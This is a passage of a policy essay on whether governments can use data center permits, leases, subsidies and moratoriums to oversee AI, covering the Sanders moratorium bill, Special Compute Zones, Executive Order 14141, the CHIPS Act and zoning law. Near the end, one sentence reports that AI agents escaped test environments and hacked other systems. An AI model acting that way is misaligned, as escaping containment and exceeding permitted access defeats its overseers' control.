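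The dispute supports much of what the critics say. An exemption let xAI start before it had to argue its case, and the number of turbines more than tripled in about a year. Once the site was running, a governor and the federal government had reasons to protect it. But the Trump administration already wanted more data centers and might have backed xAI before it built anything. The military relies on Grok because of what the model can do, and an air permit would not have changed that unless it had kept the data center small. xAI also remains subject to the law despite the exemption. A private group can still ask a judge to impose penalties and pollution controls, though going to court has taken far longer than refusing a permit would have.

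### A pause until Congress regulates AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to make permission to build AI data centers depend on AI rules. They announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The Senate bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The sponsors say they want to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

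The pause would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts, a fiftieth of a gigawatt campus, if they have the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics
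- new AI data centers create union jobs, take no subsidies, don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and go only where the affected communities accept them

The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so that companies couldn't build with American chips somewhere less strict.

Companies can now keep building data centers while Congress fails to agree on AI rules. Under the moratorium, a deadlock in Congress would stop construction, giving companies a reason to help pass the rules instead of blocking them. This is the strongest form of the case for withholding permission, because it uses developers' need to build to get rules on AI itself.

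The moratorium might not lead to safeguards. Companies could put their effort into repealing it instead, and a later Congress could repeal it without passing any. Existing data centers would keep running, so companies could still train models with the chips they already had. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a nationwide moratorium would be a "blunt and economically costly response" to data centers' effect on electricity bills, and that developers should pay for the power infrastructure they need.

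In March the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its prospects have since improved. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium. But the current bills expire when the new Congress begins in early January. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could veto a new one.

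States may act sooner. New York has already paused state permits for the largest data centers, and a bill with strict new rules is on its way to the governor, as Dalban reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026).

Many supporters of a pause talk more about electricity bills than about AI. In November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine cited costs, the grid, pollution and health. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide moratorium with exceptions for projects that don't raise water or power bills, pollute, or involve secret deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). If developers met those demands, much of the coalition might lose interest before Congress passed any rules for AI.

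### Few of the conditions concern AI

Most of these critics' demands would apply equally to data centers that aren't used for AI, such as those that store photos. The table sorts the main demands by how much they would affect AI development.

| Demand | Who makes it | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on noise, water use and pollution | AI Now | None directly, though they can delay a site or make it more expensive |
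| Limits on electricity use | AI Now | Cap how much computing a site can do, whatever its purpose |
| Monthly electricity reports | AI Now | Give a rough idea of how heavily the chips are being used |
| Names of all companies behind a project | AI Now | Show who owns and runs the chips, but not who rents them |
| A halt to new construction | Sponsors of the moratorium | Slows the growth of compute in the United States |
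| Federal approval before release | Sponsors of the moratorium | Lets the government keep a model off the market |

Operators such as Amazon sell computing to many other companies, so a county that knows who owns a data center still doesn't know what those customers are doing. AI Now recognises this gap and therefore wants data center laws "passed hand in hand with AI regulations" that ban harmful uses. Its toolkit treats AI regulation as a separate topic from permits.

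The moratorium bill has a similar gap. It would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on AI data centers' finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, but not on the number of chips or the models that run on them. The secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but only to check compliance with the pause and gather information for those reports. The bill would require federal approval before a company releases a model, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own use might never have to seek approval.

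A county could try to make a permit depend on safety tests for models, but it would probably lose in court, because zoning conditions generally have to relate to how a project uses land and affects its neighbors. It could more plausibly ask how many chips the site will hold, since that helps predict demand for power and cooling. The answer would give officials a measure of the site's computing capacity, which neither AI Now's list of conditions nor the moratorium's reports would provide.

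## The case that building at home on conditions adds leverage

The critics want governments to withhold permission until developers accept terms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors faster technological development, would rather they grant it quickly and ask for something in return. In early 2025 it proposed that the federal government help companies build very large AI data centers in the United States, on condition that the companies protect their models from theft.

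The argument starts with jurisdiction. US officials can inspect a data center in Tennessee, subpoena its owner, or ask a court to shut the site down. They would need the host government's help to do the same in Abu Dhabi. Export controls give Washington some influence over American chips abroad, but officials have more trouble checking what happens to them there.

A company can train a model wherever it finds enough power, because the model's users can be far away. The Institute for Progress therefore expects the country with the best training sites to have "outsized influence over AI more broadly". It wants those sites in the United States, where the government could oversee the development of powerful models and American intelligence agencies could help protect them. (How many companies would really build abroad is a separate question.)

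Tim Fist, who works on emerging technology at the institute, argues in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* that building at home would also give the government the option of withholding frontier models from adversaries if the models proved very useful for cyberattacks or weapons design. Location alone wouldn't give officials the legal authority to do that, but it would make an order easier to enforce.

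### Why companies might accept conditions

Strong security is expensive and can slow researchers down. AI companies are racing each other, so one that pays for protection against Chinese state hackers may fall behind those that don't. The company would also bear the full cost of preventing a theft, even though much of the harm would fall on the public. The Institute for Progress calls this a market failure. It cites a 2024 RAND Corporation study, which found that protecting models from the most capable attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make.

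Model theft can also weaken a government's later power over AI. Regulators can order an American company to withdraw a dangerous model, but the order won't affect a stolen copy running in another country.

The Institute for Progress thinks faster access to power is the most valuable thing the government can offer in return. By its figures, an AI chip of the generation before last cost about $45,000 to buy and house, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, while its electricity cost about $550 a year. If 100,000 of these chips sat idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, their owner would lose more than $1.1 billion of their value, about twenty times what it would have spent on electricity. The owner would therefore care much more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply.

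Power projects can take many years. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the institute's proposal, Datta (2025) gives the example of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest. Its public review began in 2014 and it had its first approvals by 2020, but lawsuits helped delay completion until 2024. Datta argues that if the government can offer companies more speed and certainty than that, it can require adequate security in return.

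### Special Compute Zones, step by step

The Institute for Progress calls the bargain a Special Compute Zone, a region where the federal government would make it easier to build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of connected computers that can work on the same task, and one this large would probably span several data centers. According to the institute, a 5-gigawatt cluster would be about 50 times larger than the biggest clusters of early 2025. The zones might eventually hold tens or hundreds of gigawatts.

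The president would first appoint an official to coordinate the federal agencies. That official would look for suitable places, such as retiring coal plants, existing nuclear sites, areas with geothermal potential, and federal land. Federal land is attractive partly because local governments have little control over it.

The next step is to get the power equipment. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make suppliers fill national defense orders before others. The Institute for Progress proposes using it to get gas turbines and transformers, because one large turbine maker had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. This would help the zones immediately, but unless suppliers also made more equipment, utilities elsewhere would wait longer for turbines.

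The same law allows federal loans for industries important to defense. The government could lend money for new reactors or geothermal plants that private lenders consider too risky. It could also create categorical exclusions from NEPA for work that disturbs no land, such as designing a plant or ordering its parts. Federal loans could then pay for that work before the full environmental review was complete.

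Some of the other legal tools go much further. One clause allows certain defense lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The Institute for Progress thinks the clause might let agencies waive NEPA, and perhaps override state environmental rules and local zoning. It concedes that defense projects under this law have so far gone through NEPA reviews, which federal regulations require. It also suggests classifying sensitive environmental studies, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. Neighbors and local officials could then know less about what companies were building in the zones, even though the federal government would know more.

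In return, companies would have to meet several existing federal security standards, including the strictest level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors. Among other things, the standards limit each employee's access to the data that employee needs. The Institute for Progress doesn't consider existing standards sufficient against the most capable attackers, so it would also have federal agencies:

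- help design the data centers and the networks between them
- screen people who will have access to sensitive hardware or data
- track and protect shipments of equipment
- attack the sites in tests to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

This would give the government information and staff, two parts of oversight capacity. Officials who regularly tested a site would learn how it worked and who could access the models there. If Congress later passed a law on model safety, the government would already have people who understood the largest clusters.

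But the commitments are meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model or sabotaging a site. They don't restrict what the company itself does. A company could meet every security standard and still train a model that helps people make biological weapons, then sell access to it.

The Institute for Progress's proposal also sets out no penalty of its own for companies that break their promises. It points to other programs that attach security conditions to federal money, chiefly the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which lets the Commerce Department reclaim subsidies for semiconductor factories. Reclaiming a benefit works for a loan or a grant, but less well for a faster permit or an early place in the queue for turbines, because the company has already benefited by the time anyone discovers the breach.

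The government could partly solve this by releasing land, loans and equipment in stages and checking security before each stage. AI chips last about four years, so a site's owner will regularly have to decide whether to refit it or move its computing elsewhere. Officials could ask for new commitments then, provided the owner still needed something from them.

### What Executive Order 14141 asked of companies

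President Biden tried a version of this bargain before the institute published its plan. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites to lease for "frontier" data centers, meaning those able to train a model about as capable as the best in the world. The departments were to choose companies by June 30, 2025, and the sites were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

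Applicants had to describe the AI training they planned to do at the site, something a zoning board has no reason to ask about. The winners could own the buildings, but the leases were to include conditions on security, models, money and power:

| Subject | What the company had to accept |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for protecting the site, its equipment and its "model weights", the numbers that determine how a trained model responds |
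| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to facilitate research and evaluations on models developed, run or stored at the site |
| National security | Take part in regular assessments of the models, and offer the government access on terms at least as good as market rates |
| Investors | Report who was funding the project, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk |
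| Clean power | Buy enough new clean generation to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour |
| Costs | Pay for environmental reviews, transmission lines, eventual removal of the buildings, and the land at fair market value |

The evaluation term came closer to power over AI than any ordinary building permit does. It covered even models developed by others, as long as they ran at the site. But it was fairly weak. A company had to cooperate with evaluations, though its models did not have to pass them, and the agreement gave the AI Safety Institute no power to stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so the leases would mainly have extended such agreements to other companies and made it harder for a company on federal land to withdraw.

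The order was stricter about hardware. It required the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year to protect computing equipment on its sites, with "appropriate penalties", and the Energy Department to impose similar rules where the law allowed. It attached no comparable penalty to the evaluation agreement, so if a company stopped cooperating, officials would have had to rely on whatever remedies they had put in the lease. They could also leave out some terms, because the order required each one only to the extent that it was lawful and served national defense, national security or the public interest.

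The clean power term was probably the most expensive. Under "hourly matching", a company can't cover its electricity use at night by buying extra solar power at noon. It would have needed batteries or a source that runs around the clock, such as nuclear or geothermal. Gas counted as clean only if the plant captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide.

The Institute for Progress objected to this term, arguing that gas would have to provide much of the power in the near future. It also thought the order set security standards that were too weak and offered too little help with permits and scarce equipment. Conditions like these can compete with each other, because each one makes a federal site less attractive than private land, where none of them applied. A government that insists on clean power may therefore find it harder to require model evaluations as well.

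### How the land offer outlived its conditions

President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits revoked Biden's order in one sentence. The new order's published text kept the offer of federal land but set no terms on AI models or clean power.

The Energy Department had not yet asked for bids when Biden's order was revoked, so no company had signed a lease with it on Biden's terms. The order had required officials to put certain terms in their leases. The revocation ended that requirement, but officials, as landlords, could still ask for the same terms.

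In September and October 2025, the department requested bids for its four sites, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. Developers had to take the land as it was, arrange their own grid connections, and pay to build, run and dismantle everything. In Idaho, the department expected leases to allow ten or more years of operation, with renewals only after a formal review. It offered no federal funding (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). The government would therefore have no grant to reclaim from a tenant that broke its promises. However, applicants could propose to provide computing to the government, which might let public researchers study models they couldn't otherwise afford to run.

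The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gives the fullest account of the terms the department wanted as a landlord. Officials could enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. The tenant could not sublet or transfer the lease without approval. The government could end the lease early under conditions still to be defined. When the lease ended, the government could order the tenant to remove the buildings, or it could keep them without paying for them.

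Those powers are strong, because an official who visits regularly can count the site's racks of chips, and a tenant that might lose a multibillion-dollar building has good reason to obey the lease. But these terms concern the property. A right to enter a building doesn't include a right to examine the models that run there, and a company that rents computing time over the internet is probably not a subtenant who needs approval. The request also has rules on foreign connections, so the department still had the concern behind Biden's investor term.

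These terms will not be tested at Oak Ridge soon. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the Department of Energy had stopped accepting the proposals it had requested there and had shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky.

The Kentucky project is at Paducah, where the government once enriched uranium. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the power company NextEra to build its gas plant and batteries. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes more than $100 billion of private investment, about 600 permanent jobs, and surplus electricity for the regional grid. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement. The announcement doesn't mention any condition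 on AI models.

At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the engineering contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. The NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, said any agreement would depend on "safety and security evaluations" and other approvals. It didn't say whether these requirements would cover AI models. The department had announced a similar project in March at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a former uranium site in Ohio, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

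These leases could still include a term on AI models, since the department planned to negotiate each side's rights and duties after it chose the developers, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. But neither Brookfield nor Amentum is a leading AI developer. A lease binds the company that signs it, so a condition on models would have to require the tenant to impose the same condition on the AI companies that use its chips. Biden's order would have faced the same difficulty wherever a data center's owner was not the company training the models.

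### What happened to the CHIPS Act's conditions

The CHIPS Act is a better test of the bargain, because the government did sign contracts and pay out money. Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States. To get a share, companies had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, and show how they would protect sensitive technology. According to the Institute for Progress, the Commerce Department can require regular security reports and can reclaim money or impose penalties if a company breaks the conditions.

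Congress wrote some of these guardrails into the statute. It required every recipient to sign an agreement limiting its expansion in those countries for ten years, and let the department recover the whole award after a violation. The department negotiated other terms with each company, including construction milestones the company had to reach before each payment.

The first large change to one of these contracts was a renegotiation that loosened the terms. Intel had signed an agreement for up to $7.9 billion in November 2024. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to pay the rest of the money early, along with funds from a separate defense program, in exchange for about 10 percent of Intel's shares. The new deal removed the project milestones and ended the government's right to reclaim the $2.2 billion Intel had already received or to share in profits from it. The new deal kept the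 limits on expanding in certain countries.

The government got something valuable for these concessions, but the shares gave it little control. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. As of that deal, the department had not publicly used its strongest remedy, which was to reclaim a company's subsidy for expanding in China. That may be because companies obeyed the limits, which were easy to understand and came with a large penalty.

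Intel's case suggests that a condition lasts longer when Congress requires it. The administration could trade away milestones that officials had negotiated, but it could not simply drop the limits on foreign expansion that Congress required. But one contract is weak evidence for a general rule, and the administration may have wanted to keep those limits anyway.

### Order, contract, lease and statute

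The main objection to conditional building is that the conditions may not last. Biden's order lasted 190 days. Any president who uses an order to require model evaluations can expect a successor with different views to revoke it, perhaps before the first building is finished. In 2025, the law firm Pillsbury warned developers that political transitions might also test their contracts, approvals and land deals.

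Signing a lease or contract quickly would help, because revoking an order doesn't cancel agreements already signed under it. But a contract protects the company better than it protects the condition. Suppose a lease requires the owner of a gigawatt campus to let federal experts test its models twice a year. A later administration will generally need the owner's consent to increase the tests to once a month, but the owner will probably agree readily to drop them. Officials can also keep the lease as it is and never schedule a test, and outsiders such as neighbors usually can't sue to enforce a contract between an agency and a company.

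A statute is harder to weaken. It can also bind every large data center, including those on private land, and let outsiders sue when officials do nothing, as the NAACP did over xAI's turbines in Mississippi. But Congress may never pass such a statute, and detailed rules on AI security could become outdated before Congress revises them.

| Form | Who can loosen the condition | How a government can tighten it for an existing site | What happens after a breach |
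|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | Order agencies to seek new terms, which the company may refuse | Nothing, unless a lease, contract or regulation provides a penalty |
| Grant or loan contract | The agency and the company together | With the company's consent, or as the contract allows | The agency can stop payments or reclaim money |
| Lease | The agency and the tenant together | With the tenant's consent, at renewal, or as the lease allows | The agency can end the lease and may keep the buildings |
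| Statute | Congress, or an agency where the statute allows waivers | Pass a new law | Fines, court orders or other penalties that Congress chooses |

Statutes and contracts work best together. Congress could require every company that uses federal land or loans to accept security standards and model evaluations, forbid agencies from waiving them, and let officials update the technical details. Each lease would give the government a direct remedy against the tenant, and the statute would stop a new president from quietly dropping the requirements.

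Some conditions can also last without legal protection. Once a company has installed secure hardware, separated its networks and screened its staff, it has little reason to undo that work when the order requiring it ends. Model evaluations are less likely to last, because the company has to give access again each time it trains a new model. The security conditions may therefore survive a change of president more easily than those that give the government information about AI.

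A harder problem for the institute's plan is that the government already gives companies much of what the plan would offer in exchange for conditions, and they no longer need to build in a special zone to get it. Datta blamed slow permits mainly on lawsuits, and the 2026 permitting act has weakened NEPA lawsuits against projects across the country without requiring any security commitment or model test. Trump's 2025 order also offers faster reviews without either condition.

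The government still controls some things that developers badly want, including federal land with good transmission lines, cheap loans, and priority for turbine orders. It could attach conditions to any of them, but a company will accept those conditions only if the deal gets it electricity sooner than building on private land would.

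## The case that permits are the wrong tool for overseeing AI

Some writers doubt that permission to build gives governments leverage in negotiations over AI. They point out that permits govern land, air, water and power, so a government that relaxes them loses some control over those things but very little over AI models. Critics of fast-tracking and supporters of conditional zones both think that permission to build does provide some leverage.

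In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, calls the Sanders moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it works by "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities". Purser would rather Congress "simply govern the actual technology". Congress could, for example, fund an AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models, or protect employees who report dangers to national security.

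Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, reaches a similar conclusion from free-market economics. A chemical plant and a data center that each draw 450 megawatts may create similar risks for the grid, so Depp wants regulators to treat them alike. Depp argues that the rules should depend on emissions, water use and noise, whatever officials think of the owner's business, and that a public hearing should not "become a referendum on AI itself".

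Some people who want much stricter AI rules also doubt that restricting data centers is enough. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that moratoria won't bring AI under democratic control. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) supports the local campaigns but calls them "just a starting point", and argues that states should regulate AI and tax the computing it uses.

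Most of these writers argue against moratoriums, which is easier than defending exemptions. Purser doesn't argue that counties should lose their zoning votes. Depp wants faster approvals but would also make developers pay the costs they create. Supporters of permitting reform often treat it as environmental policy, as R Street Institute does when discussing NEPA. Permits may be a poor way to govern AI and still be better than nothing. Anyone arguing that governments would lose little by relaxing permits also has to show that officials couldn't have used them to govern AI anyway. American law on permit conditions largely shows that they couldn't.

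### What officials can demand in return for a permit

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A planning office could avoid paying by refusing every permit until the owner handed something over. The Supreme Court has limited that tactic in three main cases.

In *Nollan* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The California Coastal Commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their beach. The Commission argued that the larger house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the sand would not help people on the road see it. The Supreme Court required an "essential nexus", meaning that a condition must serve the same purpose that would have justified refusing the permit.

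In *Dolan* (1994), the city of Tigard, Oregon, would let a store expand only if its owner gave up land for flood control and a bicycle path. Flooding and traffic were proper concerns, but the city had not shown that its demand matched the expansion's effect on them. The Court added a requirement of "rough proportionality" between the condition and the harm.

The third case is the US Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024). George Sheetz wanted to put a prefabricated home on his land in California, and the county charged him a traffic fee of $23,420 from a standard schedule. California's courts had held that the two tests didn't apply to fees set by elected legislators. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The opinion's example of what the tests forbid is a planning commission that grants a permit only if the owner hosts its annual holiday party in her backyard. The party has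 nothing to do with land use, but she may well agree to it because she wants the permit more than she minds hosting.

*Sheetz* did not abolish standard fees. A California court later upheld the fee challenged in that case, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case again. *Sheetz after Sheetz* (Hodges, 2026) recounts these events from the landowner's side. How closely a fee schedule must fit each property is still an open question.

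### A county that asks for model safety tests

Suppose a county will rezone farmland for a gigawatt campus only if every model trained there first passes outside safety tests. The developer sues.

The county could first argue that *Nollan* and *Dolan* don't apply. In a separate opinion in *Sheetz*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that they apply only if the same demand, made outside the permit process, would be a taking that requires compensation. An order to test a product doesn't obviously take anyone's land or money. The county's argument would be weaker if it charged a fee for the tests or required access to the building for its inspectors, because these cases limit demands for money and access to property.

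If a court did apply the two tests, the condition would probably fail the first. The county might fear that a model will help someone attack a hospital's computers, but that danger doesn't come from the use of this farmland, and it would be the same if the company trained the model in another state. Proportionality would also be hard to show, because a company can train one model across several sites and the county would struggle to say how much of the risk its own site adds.

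State law is probably the bigger obstacle, because it also limits conditions that take nothing from the owner. Counties have only the powers their states give them, and zoning is a power over land. The American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice* describes it as authority over the "siting and built form" of data centers. In *Dexter v. Town Board*, New York's highest court held that zoning conditions must "relate only to the real estate involved", regardless of who owns or occupies it. The court repeated the rule in *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988).

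Other states put the limit differently. Michigan State University Extension's *Zoning approvals are limited as to what conditions can be imposed* warns local officials that they have no "blank check" and should tie each condition to a standard in their zoning ordinance. The UNC School of Government gives similar advice in North Carolina. A county there could try to write an AI safety standard into its ordinance, but the developer would then ask which state law lets a county regulate AI. A zoning statute is unlikely to grant that authority.

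The table applies these rules to several conditions the county might consider.

| Condition on the campus | Harm the county could cite | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to widen a road | Construction traffic | Lawful, if the cost roughly matches the project's share of the traffic |
| Limit generator noise | Disturbance to neighbors | Lawful |
| Report power and water use every month | Strain on local supplies | Lawful, as a way to check other limits |
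| Pay into an AI safety fund | Misuse of models | Unlawful, because the payment has no link to land use |
| Pass model safety tests | Misuse of models | Probably unlawful, because the demand goes beyond the zoning power |

Federal environmental review is similarly limited. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, residents wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor next to the one that had failed. The Supreme Court ruled that NEPA did not require this, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In 2025 the Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. An agency that approves a data center's wetland permit would have even less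 reason to study what the models might do. NEPA had never provided a review of AI, so Congress did not remove one when it weakened NEPA in the 2026 permitting act.

This argument applies to the permits that exist now. Congress or a state could create a permit for AI safety, and a condition about model tests would fit that purpose. Belfield's proposal to tie chip access to oversight comes close to this.

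Governments also have more freedom to set conditions when they offer a benefit that a developer can do without. Pennsylvania's GRID Standards, which Governor Josh Shapiro introduced, give data center developers faster permits, tax incentives and state support if they accept certain terms. A developer can refuse and go through the ordinary process. The state House voted 134–68 in June 2026 to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act. Depp objects to the standards as central planning, because officials can't know in advance which power sources or contracts will work best. The terms he describes cover energy, labor, reporting and community benefits. Pennsylvania could try adding a term on model testing, which would have a better chance in court than the county's zoning condition.

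### Powers that reach developers directly

If permits are unsuited to enforcing AI rules, governments need laws that apply to the companies themselves. In September 2024, Belfield sorted the duties that governments were beginning to impose into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing security measures, reporting large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. Each duty could become stricter over time. For example, companies could be required to get approval for a training run, and regulators could be given the power to authorize releases based on the test results.

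That progression has been uneven. The United States dropped its federal reporting order in January 2025, while the European Union and some American states went further. The table shows where the main instruments stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Status | Does a siting exemption weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An EU regulation adopted in 2024 | Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No. It covers models sold in the EU, wherever the company trained them |
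| State frontier-AI laws | States' general power to protect public safety | California's has applied since January 2026; New York's is due to take effect in January 2027 | Not directly, though the state may lose records that would help it check companies' figures |
| Chip export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In force. A rule of November 19, 2026 added license requirements for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | No, though they do little to control what American companies train at home |
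| Procurement | Agencies' power to set contract terms and exclude risky suppliers | In use, and in dispute in court | No, unless the agency comes to depend on the supplier |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress's power over interstate commerce | A bill from September 2026, which expires in early January unless Congress passes it | Not legally, but officials would have more sites to police |

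California's law, SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The law doesn't require any model to pass a test. It also faces pressure from the federal government, which has repeatedly tried to block state AI laws, according to AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*.

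The EU may soon make its first serious use of its new powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research and so doesn't cover this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission will have strong powers over models on the market but much weaker ones over models that companies haven't released.

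Procurement gives a government leverage, but the government won't necessarily use it for safety. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

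Neither dispute was over a building permit, which supports the view that siting rules and AI oversight are largely separate. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further than any existing law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote it to outlaw superintelligent AI and some of its possible precursors, and to pause advanced AI development in the meantime. It would apply to a company whether or not its data center had gone through hearings.

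Permits and AI oversight aren't entirely separate, because permits can produce evidence that AI regulators need. California's threshold depends on the number of operations used to train a model, and the state relies heavily on the developer for that number. Officials could check it roughly against records of a site's power use. Belfield wants auditors to receive regular usage reports from the largest data centers and compare them with inspections. An exemption that removes public emissions data, as the EPA's guidance on off-grid gas plants may do, makes such checks harder. A legislature could fix this by passing an AI law that requires the same information.

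### When delay is the only brake

Opponents of data centers can fairly reply that "govern the technology" is useful advice only to people who can get a law passed. None of the federal measures in the table that are now in force lets officials stop a training run because the model is dangerous. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (March 2026) described "very little Republican appetite for heavy-handed AI regulation". The midterms have since improved the odds of a law, but a veto is still possible.

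In *The data center bankshot*, Karpf concedes that AI "isn't primarily a zoning issue" but defends treating it as one. Victims of fake pornography often find that a website will remove an image faster for violating copyright than for harassing them, so they make copyright claims. Similarly, Karpf argues, a resident who can't influence Congress may still be able to influence the county board.

Opponents have openly taken this approach. Local Progress recommends a moratorium of at least a year. Where state law or local politics rules out a ban, it advises communities to "use every tool you have to discourage extractive development", including stringent permitting. Tech Policy Press's *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* notes that rules on energy, water and utility rates can also block a project.

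These efforts have had some effect. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects, worth about $96 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count cited in Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026). The Regulatory Review gives an estimate of $156 billion for the whole year. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 100 localities had approved pauses by July 2026.

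The dollar figures probably overstate how much computing the country lost. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and developers announce many projects they never build. Depp reports that about 1,800 projects were waiting for grid connections in Texas. Together they had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. When the state surveyed 377 companies about their plans, only 28 responded.

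Opponents of a pause disagree about whether it would slow AI. Kimball writes that a moratorium won't. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, warn that "pausing data centers is pausing AI" and that a pause would let whoever controls permits ration AI. If they are right, a government that gives up its control over permits loses significant power over AI. A Miami Herald column predicts that AI would keep growing under a moratorium, but more slowly and expensively in the United States.

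How well a pause works depends largely on how much territory it covers. A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* objects that AI companies would simply pay more for sites, which is probably true as long as another county will accept them. Singapore's pause on new data centers, from 2019 to 2022, covered the whole country, and Asterisk points out that building continued in the rest of the region. But Singapore is a small city-state with neighbors close by. A company forced to leave the United States would have to find gigawatts of power and a government that both it and Washington trusted.

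Officials can aim a delay at a place, a period of time or a size of building, but they can't easily aim it at a dangerous use of AI. New York's pause, for example, covers data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. Asterisk puts AI at about a quarter of all data center work in 2025, so a pause on large sites may also hold up ordinary cloud services. Depp argues that a pause on construction even protects the largest companies, because they can keep running the data centers they already own and can wait for the pause to end, while new competitors can't.

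Karpf hopes local fights will have a larger effect. He thinks AI companies depend on investors who believe progress is inevitable and fast. If the fights slow construction, those investors may lose faith and the bubble may burst, leaving the companies with less political power to resist regulation. Each step is possible, but opponents of data centers control only the first. A crash could also let the richest companies buy up data centers cheaply.

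Some people worried about AI risk think the strategy could backfire. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* warns that the moratorium could make AI safety look like a left-wing populist cause. Purser shares that worry but thinks the bill might also push both parties to propose better AI rules.

The power to delay a data center is also hard to turn into a rule about AI. A county board can often refuse to rezone farmland, because courts give elected officials wide discretion over such decisions. But it can't lawfully offer to approve the rezoning in return for tests of the company's AI models.

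A state is in a better position than a local government, since its legislature can regulate AI as well as land. Reason reported in September 2026 that states were joining local governments in restricting data centers, although many had expected them to override local opposition. New York now has both a frontier-AI law and a pause on permits. It could make lifting such a pause conditional on compliance with AI rules, though Brookings's account of the current order mentions no such condition.

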